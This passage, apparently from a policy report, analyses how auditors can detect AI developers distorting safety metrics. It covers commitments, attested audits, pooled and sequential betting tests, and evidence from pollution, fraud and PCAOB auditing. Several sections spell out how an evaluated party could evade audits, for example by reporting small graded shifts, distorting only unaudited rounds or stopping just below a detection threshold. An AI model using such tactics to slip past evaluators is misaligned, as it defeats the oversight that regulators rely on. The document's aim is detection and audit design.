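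Inspectors use more precise instruments to find smaller defects. For gross defects in spent fuel, they can use viewing devices that pick up the faint light the fuel gives off under water. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) reports that the IAEA has approved these devices for confirming that the fuel is there. For partial defects, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes a gamma-ray scanner that can detect the removal of a single fuel pin. An older IAEA manual pairs large defects with a tester that gives a yes-or-no result and medium defects with one that measures a quantity. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* uses the number of measurements of each kind and the instruments' precision to estimate the overall chance of detecting a diversion.

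Tests that check items one at a time may miss small biases. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains that the IAEA's plans compare the difference between each item's declared and measured values with a threshold. Combining the differences across all measured items detects bias defects better. If each measurement has a standard error of 5%, a 1% loss from a single item would go unnoticed. If the errors are independent, the usual formula shows that averaging the differences over about 155 items would detect a 1% loss from each item 80% of the time.

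An attack attempt either succeeds or fails, so a false entry in the records behind an attack success rate is completely wrong, not slightly off. But some metrics average graded scores, such as harm ratings from 0 to 10. A developer could lower every rating by a tenth of a point without making any single record look wrong. To catch this, the auditor would have to test the average difference between the developer's ratings and its own, which would take many more records than finding one false entry.

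### Fixing the records in advance

A sample of 150 records contains only one or two of the 20 false entries in the running example. If the developer learned which records the auditor had chosen and could still edit them, it would need to correct only those one or two entries to pass the check.

The developer can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment, like the one in the hidden-query audit described earlier. It computes a digest of each record, combines the digests in pairs repeatedly until one remains, and publishes that one before the auditor draws the sample. If a record were changed later, the recomputed final digest would no longer match the published one. For a set of 2,000 records, the developer can prove that a record belongs to the set by supplying 11 other digests, without revealing the other records.

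A commitment takes almost no effort to make, but it doesn't prove that the records are true or complete. To reveal discarded runs, the developer would have to register every run in advance in an append-only log held by an outside body. The developer would then have to explain any registered run without a published result. Runs on computers outside the logging system would still not appear.

Special hardware can tie a result to the model and the test that produced it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The hardware then signs a statement linking digests of both to the result, and the system publishes it in a public log. This rules out false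 entries and forged responses if the hardware is secure and everyone trusts its manufacturer. Users can also receive signed proof that their answers come from the audited model, but only if the model also runs inside such an environment when it answers them.

The prototype tested Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts for each of three tests. Generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor. At these prices, the sealed environment cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper reports 21.7 times, which is the ratio for ordinary cores.

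If each of 2,000 attack attempts took 500 tokens, the sealed test would cost about $58 and take a little over six days, compared with $1.20 and under an hour and a half on the graphics processor. That is affordable for a small model. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in sealing to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, but they note that this hardware couldn't yet spread a sealed model over several processors, as large models require.

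Attestation also does not remove noise or differences between versions of a model. The prototype had to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the graphics processor. The design allows a developer to deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, so an auditor looking for a one-point shift would first have to measure the gap between the two. The compressed model gave toxic responses in 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of cases on three processor set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute these differences to randomness in its answers. A developer could therefore repeat a signed test and advertise the lowest result. The public log would expose the repeats, but not practice runs elsewhere.

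A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model with committed weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, produces a claimed value on a stated set of test sequences. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. Such proofs have required a lot of computation, and Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system for verifying model outputs as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. To cover an attack success rate, the proof would also have to include the grader's verdicts. Even then, it would not show that the developer chose the test sequences fairly, that users get the model with the committed weights, or that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

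## Do repeated audits catch a distortion that a single audit misses?

When a developer shifts every report by the same small amount, evidence of the shift grows with each audit while sampling noise partly cancels out. An auditor who pools results from several audits can therefore detect distortions that a single audit would probably miss. Pooling works less well if the developer distorts only some reports, and it fails if the developer knows in advance which reports the auditor will check. Pooling also makes small honest differences in method look like distortion.

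### Adding up the gaps

Suppose a developer and an auditor each run 1,000 tests per round on a metric with a true rate near 50%, and the developer shifts every report by one percentage point. That shift changes 10 results per round, while chance typically moves the difference between the two counts by about 22. After 12 rounds, the shift adds up to 120 results, but the typical chance difference has grown only to about 77.

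After n rounds, the total shift is n times as large but the noise is only √n times as large, so the standard error of the average gap falls from 2.24 points to 2.24/√n. The table shows the chance of detection in a two-sided 5% test, which flags shifts in either direction.

| Audits pooled | 1-point shift | 2-point shift | 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15% | 61% |
| 4 | 15% | 43% | over 99% |
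| 12 | 34% | 87% | over 99% |

Detecting the one-point shift 80% of the time would take 40 rounds, or 20 years of half-yearly audits. Pooling takes far fewer audits at the low rates of the running example. With 2,000 attempts on each side and a one-sided test, one audit catches the shift from 3.0% to 2.0% about 65% of the time, two pooled audits 89% and three 97%. Pooling also helps detect a developer that always publishes the lowest of five runs. A single audit of that size would flag it about 20% of the time, and 12 pooled audits would flag it about 90% of the time.

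These calculations assume fresh test items in every round. Suppose instead that the developer and the auditor each reuse their own 200 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each and an intraclass correlation of 0.3. If the auditor's scenarios happen to be harder to defend against, they will be harder in every round. Even unlimited rounds would therefore lower the minimum detectable distortion only from 2.7 points to 2.4.

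### Twelve reports and five audit policies

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to an auditor 12 times, representing six years of half-yearly reports by an online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act. Some of the simulation's settings come from published audits of platforms' reports, but it uses no company's actual records.

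The true value starts at 50% in most runs and typically moves by about two points per round. A higher figure looks better. In each round, the company chooses what to report and whether to test 1,000 cases or 100. The auditor commits to a policy before the first round, and the company knows it. In an audited round, the auditor flags the report if

|reported value − true value| > 1.96 × √(reported value × (1 − reported value) / sample size)

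When the reported value is 50%, this tolerance is 3.1 points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100. The table shows the round in which the first flag occurred, averaged over 30 runs, for three ways of adding five points to the true value.

| Audit policy | Every report, 1,000 cases | Every report, only 100 cases | Only reports the auditor won't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in round 6 | 6 | never | never |
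| Every third round | 3 | never | never |
| Four random dates, known to the company | 2.3 | never | never |
| Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | 3 | 3 | never |
| Rounds 5 and 9, then every round after a gap above 4 points | 5 | never | never |

The auditor always catches the steady drift at the first audited round, because five points exceeds the 3.1-point tolerance. Cutting the sample to 100 widens the tolerance enough that the auditor misses the same drift.

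The last policy in the table should have helped, because the five-point gap exceeds its four-point trigger. Burnat and Davidson's results suggest that the gap did trigger the extra audits, although they say it never did. The policy left about 20 units of harm in unaudited rounds, which matches four unaudited rounds, whereas ten would have produced 50. The auditor therefore seems to have checked every report from round 5 onwards and flagged none of them.

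All five policies treat each round separately. Pooling four audits of 100 cases each would have narrowed the tolerance from 9.8 points to 4.9, just enough to flag the drift without requiring a minimum sample size.

### Minimum sample rules

The company fails the 500-case minimum because its sample is too small, whether or not its figure is accurate. Burnat and Davidson point out that a small platform that honestly had fewer cases to report would also fail, and that companies could challenge any minimum as arbitrary. A company could also report exactly 500 cases, where the tolerance is 4.4 points, and a steady four-point drift would still pass every time.

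A regulator can instead derive the minimum number of attempts from the distortion it wants to catch. At a reported attack success rate of 2.0%, keeping the tolerance below one percentage point takes about 750 attempts. That is enough only if the auditor knows the true rate, as it does in the simulation.

### Allowing for the auditor's own noise

The simulated auditor knows the true value, which real auditors have to estimate. The simulated company's distorted reports also contain no sampling noise, so the gap is exactly five points every time. If the company's 1,000 cases had ordinary noise and the auditor still knew the true value, one audit would catch the distortion 89% of the time instead of always. If the auditor also had to estimate the true value from 1,000 cases of its own, and widened its tolerance to allow for the added error, that rate would fall to 61%.

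Repeated audits also give an honest company more chances to fail. Burnat and Davidson tested this by adding sampling noise to honest reports. With four audits, the auditor flagged 16.5 to 19.5% of honest companies at least once. Raising the threshold for a flag from 1.96 to 2.50 standard errors reduced this to between 4% and 6.5%.

The higher threshold makes separate tests less likely to catch a distortion than one pooled test. With 1,000 cases on each side, four separate tests with a threshold of 2.50 standard errors would catch the five-point drift 87% of the time, compared with over 99% for one pooled test. For a two-point shift over 12 rounds, separate tests with a suitably raised threshold would catch it 26% of the time, compared with 87% for a pooled test.

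Pooling loses this advantage when only some reports are distorted. If a company shifts only three of 12 reports by five points, the average shift is 1.25 points. A pooled test catches this distortion about half the time, while 12 separate tests catch it about 60% of the time.

A pooled test would miss gaming that barely shifts the average. One simulated company reports each value two rounds late, so its figure is too high in some rounds and too low in others, and the average gap is close to zero. If the true value steadily worsened, however, the delay would always favour the company and the gaps would add up.

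### Secret audit dates

The company that distorts only between audits escapes detection under all five policies because it knows the audit dates. Burnat and Davidson expect it to lose this advantage if the auditor draws the dates privately, but they didn't simulate that case.

The effect is easy to calculate. If the auditor secretly picks four rounds out of 12 and the company distorts three, the chance that none of the three is audited is

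(9/12) × (8/11) × (7/10) × (6/9) ≈ 25%

The company therefore faces at least one audit about 75% of the time. The chance is 33% if it distorts one round and 97% if it distorts six.

An auditor can check a distorted round and still miss the distortion. If each audit catches a five-point shift 61% of the time, the auditor catches a company that distorts three rounds about half the time. If the auditor raises the threshold to limit false alarms over four audits, the chance of catching the company falls to about 36%. A one-point shift would nearly always go undetected.

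The simplest way to keep the dates secret is to draw them after the company has submitted its reports. This works if the auditor can still get the model or a fixed set of records from each round. An auditor that has to ask for access before each test reveals the date.

### Looking at the results after every round

An auditor who pools results will want to check the total after each round and stop once the answer is clear. But an ordinary 5% test is valid for only one look. An auditor who applies it to the running total after every round will wrongly flag about 13% of honest developers by the fourth look and 19% by the tenth. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that with unlimited looks, a false alarm eventually becomes certain.

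Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results. The classic one is Wald's sequential probability ratio test from 1945. In the running example, it divides the probability of the results so far under a suspected rate of 3.0% by their probability under the reported rate of 2.0%. The ratio starts at 1. Each successful attack multiplies it by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each failed attack multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

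For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the auditor flags the figure if the ratio reaches about 0.80/0.05, or 16, and clears it if the ratio falls to about 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. Reaching a decision takes about 860 attempts on average if the true rate is 3.0% and about 690 if it is 2.0%, compared with 1,400 for the fixed-size test. Some audits will take longer, and the average is highest, at about 1,040, when the true rate is roughly halfway between those two rates.

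*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) adapted this approach to check whether the gap between two groups exceeds a legal tolerance. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching a conclusion. The paper treats its stopping limits as practical settings because Wald's error rates aren't guaranteed when each hypothesis covers a range of values.

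### Tests based on betting

Betting-based tests limit the false alarm rate even if the auditor looks at the results to decide when to stop. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the reported figure at odds that would be fair if the figure were true. If the figure is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor that flags the figure only when the stake reaches 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

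Wald's ratio is one such bet. If the true rate is 2.0%, an attempt multiplies the stake on average by

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

so the auditor neither gains nor loses on average. Suppose the auditor makes 500 attempts per round and finds 15 successes each time, a rate of 3.0%. Each round multiplies the stake by 1.5¹⁵ × (0.97/0.98)⁴⁸⁵, or about 3.03. The stake grows to 3.0, then 9.2, then 27.7, so the auditor flags the figure in the third round. With 10 successes per round, a rate of 2.0%, only 5% of the stake would be left after three rounds.

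Reaching 20 takes about 1,350 attempts on average if the true rate is 3.0%. Wald's test is faster partly because it wrongly clears one in five distorted figures.

This example treats 2.0% as a fixed claim. If the figure has sampling noise, the auditor can instead bet on which side recorded each success. When both sides make the same number of attempts and the figure is honest, each success is equally likely to be the developer's or the auditor's. An auditor who expects a 60/40 split multiplies the stake by 1.2 for each of its own successes and by 0.8 for each of the developer's. If the auditor records 60 successes and the developer reports 40 in every round, a starting stake of 1 grows to about 7.5 after one round and 56 after two.

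The bet has to suit the size of the distortion. An auditor who bets on a rate of 3.0% tends to lose money if the true rate is below about 2.47%, even if it is above the reported 2.0%. Zhou and colleagues update the bet from earlier results instead of fixing it in advance, and this version usually detected more failures in their experiments.

Zhou and colleagues sometimes needed as few as 20 cases, but the failures were large. In one experiment, an AI system extracted information from clinical notes, and the auditor looked for types of information on which its accuracy was below 83%. Accuracy on the worst type was 58%. Their auditor also chooses cases where it expects the system to fail. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but they caution that such a sample can't test average performance. An auditor checking an attack success rate can stop whenever it likes, but it still has to choose attacks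 by the stated method.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) used betting to detect a distortion repeated across many responses. AI companies often charge by the token, and the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens, so a company could report more tokens than its model generated. The auditor compares each reported number with the average number of tokens the model would use for that text, and raises or lowers its stake based on the difference.

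In simulations with three small open models, the auditor caught, within roughly 70 responses, companies that added at most about three tokens per response. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each honest company. The method requires access to the model's probabilities for each next token, and smaller or fading distortions take longer to detect. The auditor can also use old bills, so it may still catch a company that stops overcharging when an audit begins.

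### Distortion that starts late

A long honest record can make later distortion harder to detect. Suppose the developer in the betting example is honest for six rounds and then starts reporting 2.0% when the true rate is 3.0%. By then, the auditor's stake has typically shrunk to about 0.003, and it takes eight more rounds to reach 20.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by ignoring evidence from before the distortion began. The auditor adds up the logarithms of the round-by-round ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

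new total = max(0, old total + log of this round's ratio)

With the same limit of 20 (a total of about 3.0 in natural logarithms), the auditor typically flags the developer after three distorted rounds. But the resets make false alarms more likely, so the limit guarantees an average of at least 20 honest rounds before a false alarm, rather than a 5% chance of ever raising one.

Zhou and colleagues keep the 5% guarantee by dividing the stake among bets that start at different times. If the auditor puts a twelfth of its stake on each possible starting round, it typically flags the same developer after five distorted rounds. Combining a divided stake with adaptive bets gave the highest power of the four betting methods they compared.

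### A developer that tracks the evidence

A developer that knows the auditor's test can calculate how much distortion will go undetected. In *Strategic Self-Consistency*, Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied this for companies that ask a model the same question several times, return the most common answer and charge for every attempt. In their simulations, the company generates unnecessary answers and rearranges them so that each one appears necessary.

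The auditor divides the probability that a cheating company would report the sequence by the probability that an honest one would. With a 10% false alarm rate, it flags the company if this ratio reaches 10. The company calculates the same ratio and stops just before that point. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model still produced an average of 101 extra answers per question. The median was 5, so most of the overcharging came from a few questions.

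The auditor can make this harder by multiplying the ratios from different questions. If each ratio is 1.5, no single question comes close to the limit of 10, but the product passes it at the sixth question. The company then has to keep the product below 10, which restricts how often and how much it can overcharge. Qiu and colleagues derive this result but don't test the pooled audit in their experiments.

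Honest answers tend to lower the product, so a company could also use them to make room for more cheating. Dividing the stake among bets that start at different times would limit this, because later bets don't carry the earlier losses. Keeping some questions or audit results secret would also stop the company from calculating the product exactly.

### New models and changed tests

An auditor can pool results from successive models even if their true rates differ widely. It re-tests each model, compares the result with that model's reported figure, and adds up the gaps. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) similarly presents tests designed to keep working when the model or the population changes.

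An auditor can't reuse its results from the previous model, because a real improvement would look like distortion. The auditor also needs to test each version before the developer withdraws it.

A flag also means something different when the audit rounds cover different model versions. If each model has one reported figure and the developer releases three models a year, 12 rounds take four years. By then, most of the models may no longer be in use, and a flag based on the pooled results can't show which figures were distorted. If the developer distorts only every other figure, but by the same amount, the average shift halves and the auditor needs about four times as many rounds.

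Repeated audits cause false alarms when the auditor's method differs from the developer's, because honest differences in method accumulate across audits just as distortion does. Suppose the reported rate is near 2.0%, each side makes 2,000 attempts per audit, and the auditor's grader gives rates 0.25 percentage points higher than the developer's. A one-sided test with an intended 5% false alarm rate would flag an honest developer 14% of the time after one audit and 62% of the time after 12. If the developer then changes its grader, the size of this difference may change too.

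If the auditor starts over each time the developer changes its test, it avoids combining method differences from different versions of the test, but it also loses the evidence it has gathered. In the betting example, the stake would never grow beyond about 9.2 if the developer changed its test every two rounds. The auditor can carry its stake over to each new test if it runs that test exactly as the developer does, because the next bet is then still fair when the developer reports its figure honestly.

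## How often do outside auditors in other fields find and report distortion?

When industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported about a third as many violations as independent staff measured. Under a scheme that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements, they reported more than four-fifths as many as independent staff measured. Financial auditing has no comparable rate for small distortions, because its best-known statistics mostly cover large frauds or poor audit work.

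### Finding and reporting

An auditor can fail to find a distortion, or find it and keep quiet. More tests help only with the first failure:

chance of exposure = power × chance that the auditor reports what it finds

In the running example, an auditor that makes 2,000 attempts has about 65% power. If it reports only 35% of what it finds, roughly the Gujarat proportion, the chance of exposure is 23%. Pooling three audits raises power to 97% but raises the chance of exposure only to 34%. No number of tests could raise that chance above 35%.

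A pass is also less informative when auditors don't report everything they flag. In the earlier example where 10% of figures are distorted, about 4% of those that pass are distorted. If the auditor doesn't report 65% of its flags, that share doubles to 8%, and readers can't tell from the audit report whether the auditor left any out.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in air and waste water, and send the results to the state regulator. The regulator can revoke the licences of auditors who file false reports. No audit firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly.

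Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. Regulators, auditors and plant representatives all told researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in the new scheme and left the other 240 under the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

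- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

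Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took measurements at some plants under the old scheme. These didn't affect anyone's pay, but they let researchers compare auditors' reports with independent staff's measurements under both schemes. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New scheme |
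|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement, all pollutants, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old scheme, auditors reported 7% of particulate readings as above the limit, while independent staff found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 16% of readings above the limit and independent staff found about 44%, so auditors reported roughly 35% as many violations as independent staff found. Under the new scheme, auditors reported about 86% as many.

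The obstacle was the lack of an independent measurement to compare with the auditors' reports, not sample size. If 19% of honest readings fall just under the limit, a regulator that flags any set of seven readings with four or more in that range would wrongly flag about 3% of honest sets. It would flag over 90% of sets when 73% of reported readings fall in that range.

Advance notice may explain part of the gap between the audits and the repeat visits, but it can't explain most of it. Plants knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, whereas the repeat visits were unannounced. But auditors also made appointments under the new scheme, and most of the gap disappeared there.

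Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result either. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two schemes and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new scheme got all four. There is suggestive evidence that two of them had an effect. Reported pollution had been declining, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at a plant under the old scheme also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised that readings there could be repeated too.

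Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollutant levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at the others. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

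The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected to be penalised.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300. They caution that the experiment lasted only two years, and that the staff who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with auditors.

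### Who finds corporate fraud first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases that its members have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. External auditors were the first to detect 2% of them. Tips exposed 43%, with more than half of the tips coming from employees, and internal audit exposed another 15%.

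That 2% is a share of detected frauds, so it doesn't measure how likely an external auditor is to find a fraud. The total excludes frauds that nobody found and includes many that external auditors weren't looking for. Nine in ten cases involved stealing or misusing the organisation's assets, whereas auditors of company accounts look for errors large enough to mislead investors. Only 6% of cases involved false financial statements, the closest parallel to manipulating a safety figure. Those frauds lasted a median of 24 months before detection, twice as long as the typical case.

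The frauds that external auditors found first also tended to be large. Their median loss was $334,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases, and a quarter of them caused losses below about $104,000. These figures come from only 37 cases with loss data, and they don't show whether auditors miss small frauds or other people find them sooner. The cases therefore contain little evidence about auditors' ability to notice a slight adjustment to a figure.

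### The Arthur Andersen estimate

To estimate how much fraud goes undetected, researchers need companies that suddenly come under closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest US audit firms, created such a group. After the energy company Enron, an Andersen client, went bankrupt in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists scrutinized them more closely.

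Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared former Andersen clients with companies that had used other auditors. According to Gaskell, in *Two Thirds Of Corporate Fraud Is Undetected*, the comparison covered 30 November 2001 to the end of 2003, and he quotes the researchers as finding three times as much detected fraud among the former Andersen clients.

Suppose a share f of companies in both groups commit fraud. If people detect a share d of frauds in normal times and a share D under closer examination, then

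detected fraud at other companies / detected fraud at former Andersen clients = (f × d) / (f × D) = d / D

The unknown f cancels, leaving d/D equal to about one third. D can't exceed 1, since that would mean detecting every fraud, so d is at most one third. If the new auditors and everyone else found only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate d would be about 27%. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe their estimate that two thirds of frauds go undetected as a lower bound.

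The cancellation holds only if Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. If they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, the same data would imply a normal detection rate of up to one half.

The researchers estimate the total amount of fraud by dividing the number of known cases by the detection rate. Eurasia Review's *Two Out Of Three Corporate Frauds Go Undetected* reports that about 3% of US companies were caught in a typical year, counting auditors' discoveries, corrected accounts and enforcement by the securities regulator. The study multiplies that figure by three to estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year.

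Estimates of how common corporate fraud is have changed with the analysis and depend on the definition of fraud. A 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud. According to Starling Insights' *How Common is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the published study estimates that 41% of public companies materially misstate their accounts, four times the share that commit securities fraud.

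The one-third detection rate covers discovery by anyone, so the rate for auditors alone must be lower. It is also almost no guide to small distortions, because an adjustment too slight to surface even under close examination is counted neither among the detected frauds nor in the total. Normal audits missed many of the frauds that the estimate does cover, as the Andersen clients show.

### Deficiency rates

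The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits. It lists an audit in Part I.A of its report if it concludes that the firm had too little evidence to support its audit opinion. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits on that list.

The latest figures, published in August 2026, are in Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). The four largest firms had a combined fault rate of 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported rates of 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. The rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms, at 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

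A deficiency rate measures the quality of an auditor's work, not how often the audited accounts were wrong. An auditor can do too little checking and still approve accurate accounts. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, makes this point and adds that inspectors choose particular audits and risk areas, so the results may not represent a firm's work as a whole. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges measured the pollution again, whereas PCAOB inspectors review the audit, so their figures can't show how far the client's accounts differed from the truth.

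The recent fall is hard to interpret. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in one year, with 64 audits inspected in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the probability of such a drop by chance is about 1 in 6,000, and that of the four firms' combined drop is 1 in 14,000. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the article gives three other possible causes: better audits, a different inspection method or a more lenient regulator.

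There is some reason to suspect the last two. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the results came from a mostly new board and inspection programme. Canadian Accountant reports that the regulator had also lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. None of this shows that inspectors became less strict. Having the old and new inspectors review the same audits could test this.

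### Paying auditors for violations found

Bova (2024) argues in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for each violation they find, as a regulator might do to discourage lazy auditing, would drive good auditors out of AI safety. The argument comes from evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread as people copy those who do better.

In the model, 50 auditors each choose between high-quality and low-quality work. High-quality auditors detect 60% of unsafe companies and low-quality auditors detect none, but high-quality auditors earn 1 unit less because good tools and staff are expensive. Each of the 50 AI companies sees its auditor's choice before deciding whether to develop its systems safely, but the government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart.

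Bova compares two ways of spending 1.2 units per audit. The first is a bounty paid only to auditors who catch an unsafe company. The second pays every auditor but takes the money back from those who miss an unsafe company. The table shows what auditors earn under each when companies behave safely only if their auditor is good.

| Auditor's choice | Company's response | Earnings with a bounty | Earnings with pay that can be withdrawn |
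|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | Safe | −1 | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 |
| Low quality | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |

A good auditor deters violations and so has none to collect a bounty for, even if the bounty is doubled. Under the alternative scheme, good auditing is profitable as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1 unit. Even then, some auditors in the simulations became complacent once companies were behaving safely, and some companies then became unsafe again.

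Bova adds that bounties could tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations. An auditor of safety figures who was paid a bounty would profit from false alarms, and could produce them by lowering its threshold or choosing a stricter grader. A reputation system that gives the most credit to auditors with the most findings could have the same effect.

The model has a large gap when distortions are small. The government can withdraw a payment only if it learns that the auditor missed something, and Bova expects it to learn this by monitoring AI companies and incidents. An unsafe system may eventually cause an accident, but no accident will reveal that a developer reported 2.0% instead of 3.0%. The government would need something like Gujarat's repeat measurements to detect that.

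Those measurements must also be frequent and precise enough to deter concealment. Suppose an auditor can win another contract worth one fee by hiding the one-point distortion. If a second auditor re-runs one audit in five, with 2,000 attempts, it has a 13% chance (0.2 × 65%) of catching the concealment. The penalty must then exceed about 7.7 fees (1/0.13) to make concealment unprofitable, so withdrawing the fee would not be enough. The same checks would wrongly penalise an honest auditor in about 1% of its audits.

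Checking the auditor's records can be much cheaper. If the first auditor relabelled 20 successful attacks as failures, rescoring about 270 records would expose this 95% of the time, under the conditions described earlier. If the regulator did this for every audit, a penalty slightly larger than one audit fee would be enough to deter relabelling.

### The Gujarat design with few developers and few auditors

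Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has few developers and few organisations that can test their models, so each part of the Gujarat design needs to be examined separately.

Payment from a central fund carries over best to AI audits, because it works the same way with three auditors as with 42. The fee has to cover the necessary work. If it paid for 500 attempts when the audit needs 3,000, it would repeat the problem in Gujarat's old market, where the going price was too low for honest measurement. Contributions to the fund also have to be compulsory. If five developers each paid a fifth of it voluntarily, any of them could threaten to withdraw 20% of the auditors' income.

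Random assignment is weaker when there are few auditors. It still prevents a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with the next audit, but the developer can offer other rewards, such as jobs, consulting work or early access to models. With three auditors, each would audit the same developer about one time in three, so a favour could be returned at a later audit. Excluding auditors with conflicts of interest could leave none to choose from.

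Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI audits if setting up the developer's harness takes weeks, but they would also give auditor and developer more time to become close. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to matter more in concentrated markets, where each auditor has more to lose, but note that recent US history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

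With only a handful of AI audits a year, a regulator could recheck all of them instead of one in five. Finding someone to do the rechecks is harder. The engineering colleges that rechecked pollution audits in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution and never competed for the audits. A second AI auditor would often be a competitor of the first, which gives it a reason to find fault, or a regular partner that has a reason to overlook problems. A government testing institute could avoid both problems if it doesn't sell audits itself. It would need prompt access to the same version of the model, because an updated model could give different results even if the first audit was honest.

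Paying auditors for accuracy would need the most redesign. The Gujarat scheme ranked auditors and paid the bottom quarter less, which makes little sense with only three auditors and would penalise any auditor that came last by chance. A fixed standard would work better, and the regulator could set one using audits whose correct results it already knows.

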